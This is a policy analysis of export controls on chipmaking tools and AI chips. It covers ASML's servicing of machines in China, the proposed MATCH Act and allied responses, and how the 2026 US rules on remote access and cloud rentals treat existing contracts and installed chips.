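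ASML replies that tighter limits would speed up China's development of its own machines. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, made this argument in October 2026 about the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would press allies to restrict both sales and servicing. Paul Triolo, an analyst at a consulting firm, similarly said in CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that Chinese efforts would get "a huge shot in the arm" if ASML had to withdraw its engineers. He said plants would have to adopt domestic machines sooner, and the makers of those machines would learn from the experience. ASML has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, though the argument may still be correct.

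Both sides also worry about copying. US lawmakers warn that China can reverse-engineer spare parts as well as use them to repair its tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China*. Critics of a service ban say Chinese companies could take apart and copy the machines they already own. Stopping the flow of parts would do little to prevent copying because China already has hundreds of machines to study, and a ban would give Chinese companies a stronger reason to copy them.

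There is some evidence that restrictions encourage China to make its own equipment. CNA reports that limits on American suppliers have already increased the use of Chinese tools in other categories. Bernstein Research estimates that China's self-sufficiency in chipmaking equipment rose from 16% in 2024 to 21% in 2025, including 27% in deposition tools and 31% in dry etching. The restrictions don't explain all of this growth, because Beijing has been funding domestic suppliers for more than a decade. CNAS cites that history to argue that China would pursue self-sufficiency with or without a service ban.

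Lithography is harder to replace. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai would make about five immersion machines that year and about 20 in 2027. An analyst at Jefferies, an investment bank, noted that earlier reports of such progress had proved false. Triolo himself said it is very difficult to make immersion machines that run around the clock for a year. Even if the company meets its targets, it will have built about 25 machines by the end of 2027, less than a tenth of the fleet China has imported.

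Ending service would probably slow China for a few years and strengthen its toolmakers after that. Dassen conceded that limits on immersion technology "might slow down China" but said they would not stop it from building its own equipment. The length of the slowdown is a guess, because the one-year estimate has little support. The case for a ban is strongest if the next two or three years of AI development matter much more than the following ten.

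Supporters of a ban also differ on which machines should lose service. CTS proposes restricting parts and maintenance for machines at advanced-chip plants. But CTS warns in its study that companies can move a whole machine or its key components from an ordinary plant to a restricted one, or upgrade the ordinary plant. Fedasiuk and Torres would base the restriction on what a machine can do, whoever operates it. That would be harder to evade, but it would cut off plants that use capable machines only for ordinary chips and cost ASML more of its service revenue.

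A ban would also put ASML in legal trouble in China. According to IO+, under decrees that Beijing adopted in 2026, a foreign company can be punished severely if it breaks a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions. If ASML has promised a Chinese plant several more years of maintenance, it could be in the same position as Dresser France in 1982, with one government telling it to stop work and another telling it to continue.

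## How do chip-tool suppliers press one another to match controls?

American controls on chipmaking tools achieve little if Chinese plants can buy similar tools from the Dutch company ASML or from Japanese suppliers. Washington has therefore spent years pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt controls like its own. It began with private talks and later claimed authority over certain foreign machines unless their home government also controlled them. The MATCH Act would go further by giving allies a deadline to do so.

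### The 2023 understanding

The United States had an early success during Donald Trump's first term, when it pressed the Netherlands to stop the sale of an ASML extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the partisan opinion newsletter Amuse on X, which opposes the act, reports that the machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale under its own rules. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. The machine never shipped, so the Dutch evidently made no exception for a sale already in progress.

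In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a broader understanding on chipmaking tools, but none of them has published its text. The national rules that followed are public, and took effect in Japan that July and in the Netherlands that September. Both governments presented these rules as their own decisions, and neither named China as the target.

Because the text is secret, outsiders can't tell what the three governments agreed about machines already in China. The Dutch and Japanese may have insisted on keeping their servicing business, or the negotiators may have left the subject for later. The United States pressed the Dutch over servicing in 2024, which suggests that Washington, at least, did not consider the question settled.

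The United States restricted its own companies in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands took most of a year to follow. ChinaTalk describes this as a pattern in which Washington tightens first and gives the other two time to catch up. Chinese buyers' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Some of this growth came from plants that make ordinary chips, but the delay gave Chinese buyers time and reason to buy before the allied controls began, much as the gap between a rule's announcement and its cut-off date does.

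### How US rules spare allies with similar controls

US export law normally covers a foreign-made machine only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. In October 2023 BIS lowered that share to zero for some immersion machines going to advanced-chip plants. It exempted machines exported from a country that already had them on its own control list. An ally could therefore spare its companies US licensing for these machines by adopting the control itself.

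The Dutch matched the American controls a year later. In September 2024, ASML told shareholders that licensing of its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines would move from the American government to the Dutch one, according to Amuse on X. The newsletter treats this as proof that the president already has enough power to bring allies into line. The move is good evidence of that for new sales but weaker evidence for servicing, which the Dutch still mostly allow.

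BIS used the same approach in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. That rule can cover a machine made entirely abroad if its makers used American technology. BIS exempted exports from a list of countries that included the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan.

These exemptions protect a country's control over its own exports, not any particular contract or machine, and BIS can withdraw them by changing its regulations.

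### What the MATCH Act would require

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, H.R. 8170 in the House and S. 4281 in the Senate, has several versions. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) is a draft from March. In April, a member offered the substitute text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up, and the Senate sponsors introduced their own bill. The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* is a draft of that Senate bill.

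All three first require American officials to list, within 60 days of enactment (90 in the House substitute), the tools that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in sufficient quantity and at comparable quality. Under the Senate draft, production is sufficient only if it would meet 75% of those countries' own demand, and quality is comparable only if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use the tool as the market leader's. The Senate draft also names all immersion DUV machines, so officials could not leave them off the list.

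Officials must also list Chinese plants, including those that make advanced chips, those belonging to certain companies such as the chipmaker SMIC, and those belonging to Chinese toolmakers.

The United States would then ask allied suppliers to adopt two sets of controls. One would cover the listed tools anywhere in China. The other would cover nearly all equipment going to the listed plants, and the servicing of equipment already there. Allies could write their own rules as long as these had the "same practical effect".

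If an ally has not done this by the deadline, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to its exports. The U.S. House of Representatives substitute suggests several ways:

- claiming jurisdiction over the foreign machine directly
- restricting what a foreign toolmaker may do with essential American components
- removing the exemptions that allied countries now have in US regulations

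These powers could bring a machine under US rules if it contained any controlled American content, or a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost any modern machine contains such a chip.

The Senate draft requires more than the House texts before this happens. For each ally, officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy, that it failed, and that further delay would materially undermine US national security. The House texts require only that officials put the ally on a list of countries that have not aligned.

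| | House draft, March 2026 | House substitute, April 2026 | Senate draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| Finding before US controls extend to an ally | The ally has not aligned | The ally has not aligned | Talks have failed and delay would harm national security |
| Allied policy on exports to listed plants | Denial | Presumption of denial | Denial |
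| Servicing at listed plants | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence, with a policy of denial |
| Exemption for existing contracts | None | None | None |
| Exemption for existing plants | Foreign-owned plants | Foreign-owned plants | Foreign-owned plants |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | None stated |

Under a policy of denial, officials refuse applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse by default, but an applicant can try to change their minds. The House substitute applies that presumption to exports, while for servicing it requires only a licence. However, it later requires officials to certify that they review service applications "under the same standard". This could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports, or that the United States and its allies must use the same test. The difference might determine whether ASML can keep most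 of its service work at these plants.

### What the act would do to existing contracts and machines

None of the three texts exempts a contract signed before the act. A machine that a Chinese plant ordered and paid for in 2026 would need a licence if ASML had not shipped it by the time the new controls took effect. In the March draft and the Senate draft, a joint venture or research agreement with a listed company is even enough to bring a partner's plant under the controls.

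The texts don't exempt installed machines in Chinese-owned plants either. A plant could keep using them, but the definition of servicing includes repair, calibration, software updates, remote troubleshooting and training. It also includes installation, so a machine that had been delivered but not yet installed could need a licence before ASML's engineers set it up.

The only real grandfathering exemption is for foreign-owned plants. The controls on listed tools exclude exports to a plant that existed on the day of enactment and "remains owned and operated" by a company from outside the countries of concern. Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China appear to qualify. The exemption covers the plant, not just the equipment inside it, so the act itself would not stop the owner from bringing in new machines, although BIS still could through its annual licences. Selling the plant to a Chinese buyer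 would end the exemption.

The legal basis for ordering foreign companies to stop servicing installed machines is hard to explain. The House substitute cites General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that bars anyone from servicing or otherwise dealing with an item when they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The rule could apply to a machine that a company had moved unlawfully into a restricted plant, but it is harder to apply to one that ASML delivered lawfully in 2019 and that has stayed in the same building since. For machines like that, BIS would probably need another basis for jurisdiction, perhaps the American parts that ASML uses for repairs.

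The deadline also gives Chinese plants time to buy. Under the House substitute, officials who want extra time must certify that it is worthwhile despite the risk of stockpiling and report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. If Chinese plants kept importing NXT:1980i machines at the estimated 2025 rate of 89 a year, they would receive almost 60 more in 240 days. The Dutch could refuse the licences, but the act would not require them to do so during that time.

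### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the substitute, then approved it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. The bill was then pending for months, and its supporters decided to attach it to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that three House committee chairmen jointly called for this on 12 November.

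American companies were divided over the bill. Amuse on X reports that in October the National Association of Manufacturers and SEMI, the chip-equipment trade association, joined a letter asking Senate leaders to reconsider the export-control amendments. They warned that technical definitions go out of date once Congress writes them into law and that rigid rules would damage cooperation with allies. The White House had reportedly asked for a narrower bill that would spare production of older chips.

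Supporters of matching controls say that foreign toolmakers take the business American companies have to give up. A House investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. But this total includes the American suppliers, so it doesn't show how much business moved from them to their foreign competitors.

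In early December the bill cleared the last major obstacle to its inclusion in the final defence text. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it along with two bills on AI chips. Negotiators had dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted tools, so ASML and other foreign toolmakers would instead need American permission to service them.

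That report relied on people familiar with private negotiations, and the leaders had not yet released the text. Both chambers still had to pass the package. If it kept the House's 240-day deadline and the president signed it in late December 2026, allies would have until August 2027 to align their controls.

Under a policy of denial, the installed machines at listed plants would lose their makers' support. Under a softer licence requirement, officials could allow safety repairs but refuse calibration for advanced chips, or allow service at one plant but not another. They could also revise these decisions every year, as BIS now can with the Korean plants. A Chinese plant could not rely on such permission in its planning as it could on a written exemption.

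### The Dutch, European and Japanese responses

The Dutch government publicly rejected the bill in November. It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch prefer to decide licences case by case and also worry about Chinese retaliation (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

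On 25 November Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on making sure the act did not pass, Zhang reports. His Chinese hosts would have welcomed the statement.

According to Amuse on X, the trade minister said the Netherlands would ask the Trump administration not to enforce the bill if Congress passed it. Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he would raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The European Union joined the Dutch objections three days after his announcement.

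American officials could plausibly grant a request for non-enforcement. Under the Senate draft, controls on an ally depend on a certification by American officials, who could instead say that talks were still going well. The House substitute leaves them less room because under its wording the Commerce Department "shall" impose the controls. But it also carries over a provision of the 2018 export control law that shields most official decisions from ordinary court review, so an American toolmaker would struggle to get a court order enforcing the rules against ASML.

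Japan's government does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. It has a lot at stake, because Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times. Japan's silence does not necessarily mean it agrees with the bill. It may be objecting privately, or it may be content to let the Dutch object and benefit if they succeed.

The Dutch have accepted American requests before, and cost is the most likely reason they are resisting now. The earlier controls stopped ASML from selling its best machines to China, but its business there still grew as Chinese plants bought older models. The MATCH Act would restrict most of those too. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect resistance to grow with the cost.

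The bill would also do some harm to other countries. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and needs more DUV machines to expand production. Hindustan Times expects the bill to tighten supplies of these chips and of older memory chips. European carmakers would therefore have reason to support the Dutch position, even though they have no stake in ASML's profits.

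### A deadline or a deal?

Amuse on X objects that a fixed deadline would make it harder for Trump to bargain. In its example, Jetten offers to immediately stop servicing the best Dutch machines at several advanced-chip plants and to let American officials verify it. In return, the Netherlands would keep deciding licences case by case for some older factories. Trump might prefer this to a wider ban that takes longer to work. Under the act, he could accept the offer only if it had the same practical effect as the American controls.

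This objection is serious, and it applies directly to grandfathering. An exemption for older machines, an obvious concession to offer a reluctant supplier, would probably fail the act's test. The House substitute also expressly forbids officials to use the extra 60 days to accept weaker allied rules.

The bill's defenders reply that the Dutch will negotiate seriously only if they know the president must act. There is some evidence for this. The Netherlands took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i after Washington had begun to license them itself, whereas American requests to end servicing, which were not backed by such a rule, have produced no clear result. But the Dutch could satisfy Washington in the licensing case with a fairly narrow control, and a credible threat works better when the other side can accept what it must do to avoid it.

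A compromise could keep the deadline but let officials accept an exemption with a fixed end date, provided the ally lists the machines and reports each service visit. The reported change to the servicing terms may allow something like this, but that can't be confirmed without the final text.

### Pressure from the customer

China can also press suppliers through the 2026 decrees on broken contracts that IO+ describes. A 2021 law already allowed Chinese companies to sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them.

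If ASML stopped work under a five-year service contract with a Chinese plant, its legal defence would depend partly on which government had ordered it to stop. If the order were Dutch, ASML could tell a Chinese court that it had no choice, because a company must obey the law of its home country. That defence would be weaker if only the United States had issued the order and the Dutch government opposed it, though the court might reject the defence in either case. A matching Dutch rule might therefore protect ASML somewhat better, but it would make the Netherlands a more likely target for retaliation.

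An exemption for existing contracts would avoid most of this conflict, since ASML could finish them and decline to renew. It would also reward any plant that had signed a long contract before the cutoff.

China has also shown that it can make a supplier's government back down. Amuse on X reports that in 2025 Trump agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended US controls to affiliates of listed Chinese firms. In return, Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths and restored trade from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch-based chipmaker whose products carmakers need. The Dutch have recently experienced Chinese retaliation, which may help explain why they are reluctant to provoke more.

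### When does pressure become a sanction?

The 2019 talks with the Dutch and the 2023 understanding were ordinary peer pressure. The threat in the MATCH Act is stronger than anything governments did to Russia or China in the nuclear disputes. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group protested and asked for explanations, but none claimed the right to decide whether China could export a reactor. Washington has leverage over ASML's machines because they depend on American parts, but it probably had no comparable leverage over the reactors.

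Even so, extending American controls to Dutch exports would not quite be a sanction in the sense used in the nuclear and missile cases, though the Dutch may not care much about the distinction. A sanction in that sense punishes a breach, and the Netherlands has not broken any agreement that outsiders know of. It would lose control over some of its exports because it declined to adopt a policy that Congress wanted.

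The step from pressure to sanction is clearer for companies. When the controls took effect, BIS would have to send the heads of foreign toolmakers letters explaining their new obligations and the penalties for violations, which under the 2018 law include large fines, prison for individuals and loss of access to American exports. A company that serviced a restricted plant without a licence after receiving such a letter could be sanctioned, much as Dresser France was in 1982.

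If an ally adopts matching controls, the United States may lift its own. If the ally then materially weakens its controls, the House substitute requires Washington to reimpose the American ones within 60 days of finding this, and it specifically mentions lax licensing as a form of weakening. This would be the closest thing to a sanction on governments. It would penalise an ally for going back on a commitment, with a deadline and a responsible official, none of which the Nuclear Suppliers Group has. An ally, however, could not penalise the United States for issuing generous licences to American companies.

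The harshest penalties would also be hard to use. Amuse on X reports that Intel designed its 14A manufacturing process to accommodate ASML's most advanced machines. Tesla says it has placed most of the initial equipment orders for a research chip plant in Texas, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries. Cutting ASML off from American lasers and software would delay these projects as well as the Chinese ones. Fines or limits on particular parts are therefore more believable threats, but a company might accept a fine if its Chinese contracts were worth enough.

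## What happens to AI chips and cloud contracts already in place when rules tighten?

An AI chip usually needs far less attention from its maker than a lithography machine does, so a government can't do much to an installed data centre by calling off the engineers. It can instead claim that its law still applies to the chips abroad, and it can stop the operator from buying more. The United States did both in 2026. The May guidance let operators keep running chips already in place for the time being, while the November rule put existing rentals to Chinese companies on a 90-day deadline. (Both measures also apply to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.)

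### The notice of May 2025

The licence requirement for Chinese companies' data centres abroad began on 17 November 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part of this requirement that covered the most powerful chips to another section of the regulations and made it part of a worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

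The older requirement was now part of a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce, so a seller could argue that BIS had suspended it along with the rest. Not all lawyers read the notice that way. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*, a legal summary of the announcement, noted that BIS had announced no plan to change its existing controls on companies with a parent in China, wherever they operated, so a cautious seller would have kept applying for licences.

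BIS took a year to answer the question publicly. In its guidance of 31 May 2026, it confirmed that the requirement still applied because the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. By then Chinese companies may have bought chips without licences, although US officials denied that there had been a gap. One unnamed source put the purchases at hundreds of thousands of chips. That single estimate can't establish the number, but purchases near that scale would explain why the guidance covered chips already in use as well as new sales.

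If a grandfathering exemption keeps old contracts under "the earlier rules", and officials have since moved or merged those rules, the parties could disagree about what the earlier rules were.

### Continued use of chips already in place

American controls still apply to a chip after it is exported. *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025), advice to operators from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that they apply "in perpetuity". Even a foreign company that only houses a tenant's servers may be liable if they contain restricted chips.

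This liability is severe because General Prohibition 10 bars people from dealing with goods after an export violation. BIS applied the rule to Huawei's Ascend chips in May 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, 2025). It presumed that the chips had needed American authorisation and never received it, so anyone who used, financed or repaired one without authorisation was committing a further violation.

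By the same logic, each day of using an Nvidia chip sold to a Chinese-owned data centre in 2025 without the required licence could be a new violation. The May 2026 guidance, however, let operators keep using such chips. BIS thus treated American chips in Chinese-owned data centres more leniently than Huawei's own chips, although the problem in both cases was a missing licence.

However, the permission protects only "bona fide" operators, a term the guidance does not define. A company that knew it needed a licence and bought the chips anyway might not qualify. The guidance also states only that operators need not stop "because of this guidance", so another rule could still require them to stop.

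It also has no cut-off date. The word "ongoing" suggests that it protects chips that operators already had on 31 May 2026, so a chip that arrived in June without a licence probably would not qualify. The operator in the hypothetical case at the start of this report, with 600 chips running and 50 in crates, could keep using the 600 and storing the 50. It is less clear whether the operator could install the 50, because that would be a new use.

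BIS can end the permission at any time by issuing a notice, so it is closer to a promise about enforcement than to a grandfathering exemption. BIS can also act against a single company. On 24 November 2026, the United States put Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six related entities on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that they were involved in diverting advanced hardware. American and Singaporean authorities were still investigating the company.

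Malaysia then arranged for its data centres to be told not to host the seven entities, lease them space or provide them services, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). Megaspeed's Malaysian arm rented space in other companies' buildings. Its chips there cannot run without power and space, so Malaysia's instruction could shut down installed equipment more directly than an American export rule could.

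### Replacing a chip that fails

The May guidance allows an operator to service its chips, but a replacement from abroad is a new export. Under the guidance, exporters must keep applying for licences unless they can use a licence exception that section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) of the regulations allows for advanced chips.

Section 740.10 of the US regulations contains an exception for replacement parts and servicing. A supplier could use it for an AI chip only if section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) keeps it available for that chip and the shipment meets the exception's conditions. An exception would not cure an earlier violation. Crowell & Moring point out that ordinary licence exceptions did not help holders of Huawei's chips, because General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver.

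National Law Review lists no licence exceptions for the November rule's new control on data centres. A supplier needs a licence to send a data centre even one replacement chip if it knows the centre provides Chinese companies with more computing than the rule allows. An operator without a licence could still use spares it already holds, so every operator has a reason to buy extra chips before a rule tightens.

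### How the November rule counts rented computing

BIS formerly held that its rules did not cover rented computing, a position it took in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It became more cautious in May 2025, warning that supplying chips to a cloud firm that trained AI models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a forbidden military or weapons use. Ordinary commercial rentals still appeared lawful.

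The new control, section 744.24, took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's computing power. It is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation, with each multiply-and-add counted as two operations. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold.

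The operator in the hypothetical case rents out half of its 600 running chips. If its tenant were Chinese, whether the rule covered the contract would depend on the chip model. The TPP values below are National Law Review's estimates.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Aggregate TPP of 300 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 4.7 million |
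| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 6.3 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 10.8 million |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 16.2 million |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, but that figure counted chips shipped to a customer, while the new threshold counts computing that Chinese companies can use.

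The rule adds up access across "linked data centers", so an operator can't escape the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Linked data centers are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system, and a digital connection is enough to link them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

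According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule does not make clear whether an operator must add together the access it gives to separate Chinese companies. If two unrelated companies each rented 200 B200s, each would have 7.2 million TPP, well under the limit, but their total would be 14.4 million.

Indirect customers count too. A Singaporean company might rent the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or simply provide a model to one. The chip supplier is supposed to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that existing rental contracts may not give the data centre the right to ask its customers for this information.

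The rule also covers changes of use. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 for its own research and rents them all to a Chinese AI developer in 2027. The chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, but BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence. According to National Law Review, sellers must now warn buyers about this when they ship chips without a licence. This requirement applies only to transactions from 19 November 2026, so owners of older chips may never have received a warning.

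The control does not cover two kinds of rental. One is computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products to online shoppers or videos to social media users, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The other is computing from data centres in the United States. Chips installed there have not left the country, so this rule would not stop a Chinese company that lost its contract in Malaysia from renting the same model of chip in Virginia.

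### The 90-day deadline

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule has no grandfather clause. Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of computing must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and a pending application is not enough. BIS will review applications case by case. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January, but submitting one doesn't postpone the licence deadline.

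The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. If BIS means a lower figure, a smaller operator could miss a deadline because it did not know the deadline applied to it.

It is also unclear what happens to an operator that carries on without a licence. Under the text, it will "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale point out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. The main control applies to exports and transfers, including changes of use, and a long-standing tenant's continued use of the same chips is none of these. The most natural reading is that BIS may deny the operator more chips, not that the old service becomes illegal on 18 February. Relying on that reading would be a serious risk for an operator, since BIS could disagree.

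The effect of this threat would depend on whether an operator needed more chips. A growing cloud firm that needs new chips every year would have to give up its Chinese customers or get the licence, but an operator with no plans to expand could keep its tenants until the chips wore out.

### Goods at sea and unfilled orders

The 30-day savings clause for shipments already under way expires around 19 December 2026, and Morrison Foerster describe it as conditional. It does not cover orders the supplier has not yet shipped.

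Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips, including those in unfilled orders, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals between preapproved entities.

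If the hypothetical operator were a Malaysian company, it could receive the 50 chips already at sea if they arrived in time. The supplier would need a licence for the 300 it had not yet made, even though the contract dated from January. An American company building next door could receive the same chips without this licence if its supplier sent BIS monthly reports. The limit on rentals, however, applies to American companies' foreign data centres too.

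An analyst at RHB Investment Bank expected orders for Malaysian data centres under construction to remain largely intact for six to twelve months because large cloud companies and other operators had made firm bookings, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Many of those companies are American and exempt, so his forecast is weak evidence of what would happen to a local operator with a signed contract and no licence.

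### Were some rentals already unlawful?

BIS claims that some of the rentals it has now put on a deadline have needed a licence since 2023. The 2023 rule covers exports "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS wrote that this requirement "has never been limited" to chips delivered to such a company. BIS reads it as also covering chips delivered to someone else if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's computing.

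The claim has some merit. "For" is broader than "to", and BIS's older advice was about the service of providing computing, while the 2023 rule is about exporting chips. A supplier that shipped 1,000 chips to Malaysia, knowing that one Chinese tenant would use nearly all of them, exported goods, arguably for that tenant.

But BIS's own conduct makes the claim hard to accept. National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting. BIS also supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access, which it would have needed less if it already had that power. Wiley's alert says US export controls did not bar such rentals before November 2026, and The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* also reported that they had not been illegal. Morrison Foerster is more cautious, calling BIS's statements about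 earlier arrangements "contestable".

The 50% test has no minimum size, so it could catch a data centre far below the 12 million threshold. The hypothetical operator would narrowly pass because it rents out exactly half its running chips, but renting one more to its tenant would put it over 50%. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. Partners that comply would probably pass the test, whatever Nvidia's reason for setting the cap.

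BIS expects companies that broke the 2023 rule to disclose the violation voluntarily. If an operator above 50% applies for a licence to keep its Chinese tenant, the application may reveal to BIS that the arrangement began years ago, but if it doesn't apply, it misses the February deadline.

The claim could also undo the protection that BIS gave in May, which covers only operators that otherwise comply with the regulations. If BIS now considers an old rental unlawful, an operator that seemed to qualify on 31 May may not have qualified, and General Prohibition 10 could apply to its chips even after the Chinese tenant leaves. BIS does not appear to have used the claim this way, but a lawyer advising the operator would have to consider the risk.

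### Does BIS have the authority?

The 2018 export control law gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale questions whether that power covers a foreign company letting customers use its computers. Congress considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended the law to cloud access. The bill had some support from both parties but did not pass.

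BIS treats a forbidden change of use as a transfer of the chip. This argument works fairly well when an operator replaces a local tenant with a Chinese one, because the chip's purpose has changed. It works much less well for a rental that started before the rule and has continued unchanged. BIS's legal case is therefore weakest for the existing services that a grandfathering exemption would have protected.

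An operator would still struggle to win in court, because the 2018 law shields most such decisions from ordinary judicial review. Morrison Foerster instead recommends raising concerns with BIS directly or in the public comments. Some officials may sympathize with these concerns. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

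### Why owned chips received better terms than rented ones

| | Guidance of May 2026 | Rule of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Advanced chips already at data centres | Computing that foreign data centres provide to Chinese companies |
| Cut-off date | None stated | Publication of the rule, 19 November 2026 |
| Treatment of what is already in place | Use, storage, disposal and servicing may continue | Operator must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue |
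| Size limit | None | More than 12 million aggregate TPP |
| How it can end | BIS gives notice | Deadline passes without a licence |

Cost explains the different terms better than danger does. A Chinese owner that had to switch off its data centre would lose the whole investment, while an operator that loses a Chinese tenant still has its chips and can look for another customer. The danger is much the same, because a thousand chips can train the same model for a Chinese company whether it owns them or rents them. Enforcement may matter as well. Operators that rent to Chinese companies often want more American chips, which BIS can withhold. A Chinese owner already needs a licence for new chips, so BIS has less to threaten it with.

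The two measures may also overlap. Chinese-owned data centres in Malaysia often do computing for their parent companies in China. The November rule covers foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, and its wording seems broad enough to include those that serve their own parents. If BIS reads it that way, the May 2026 permission would last less than nine months for the largest Chinese-owned sites, unless they obtained licences.

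### Responses from Malaysia, Singapore and China

Malaysia has the most at stake in South-East Asia. People in the industry estimate that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Some of that half runs ordinary shopping and social media services, so the share that needs a licence is probably smaller.

The Malaysian government did not know how many operators faced the deadline. After the rule took effect, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The ministry had not sent operators an official notice because it was still waiting for Washington to clarify the rule. Operators had never been required to disclose their customers, and most were under confidentiality agreements. Malaysia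 plans to require disclosure by law, but the government did not expect to introduce its data-centre bill until 2027.

Even so, the government promised to cooperate. "We will comply," said Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, and he expected talks with Washington to find common ground. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the new rules could at worst take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027, if data centres suffered six months of disruption and builders postponed a quarter of the capacity under construction.

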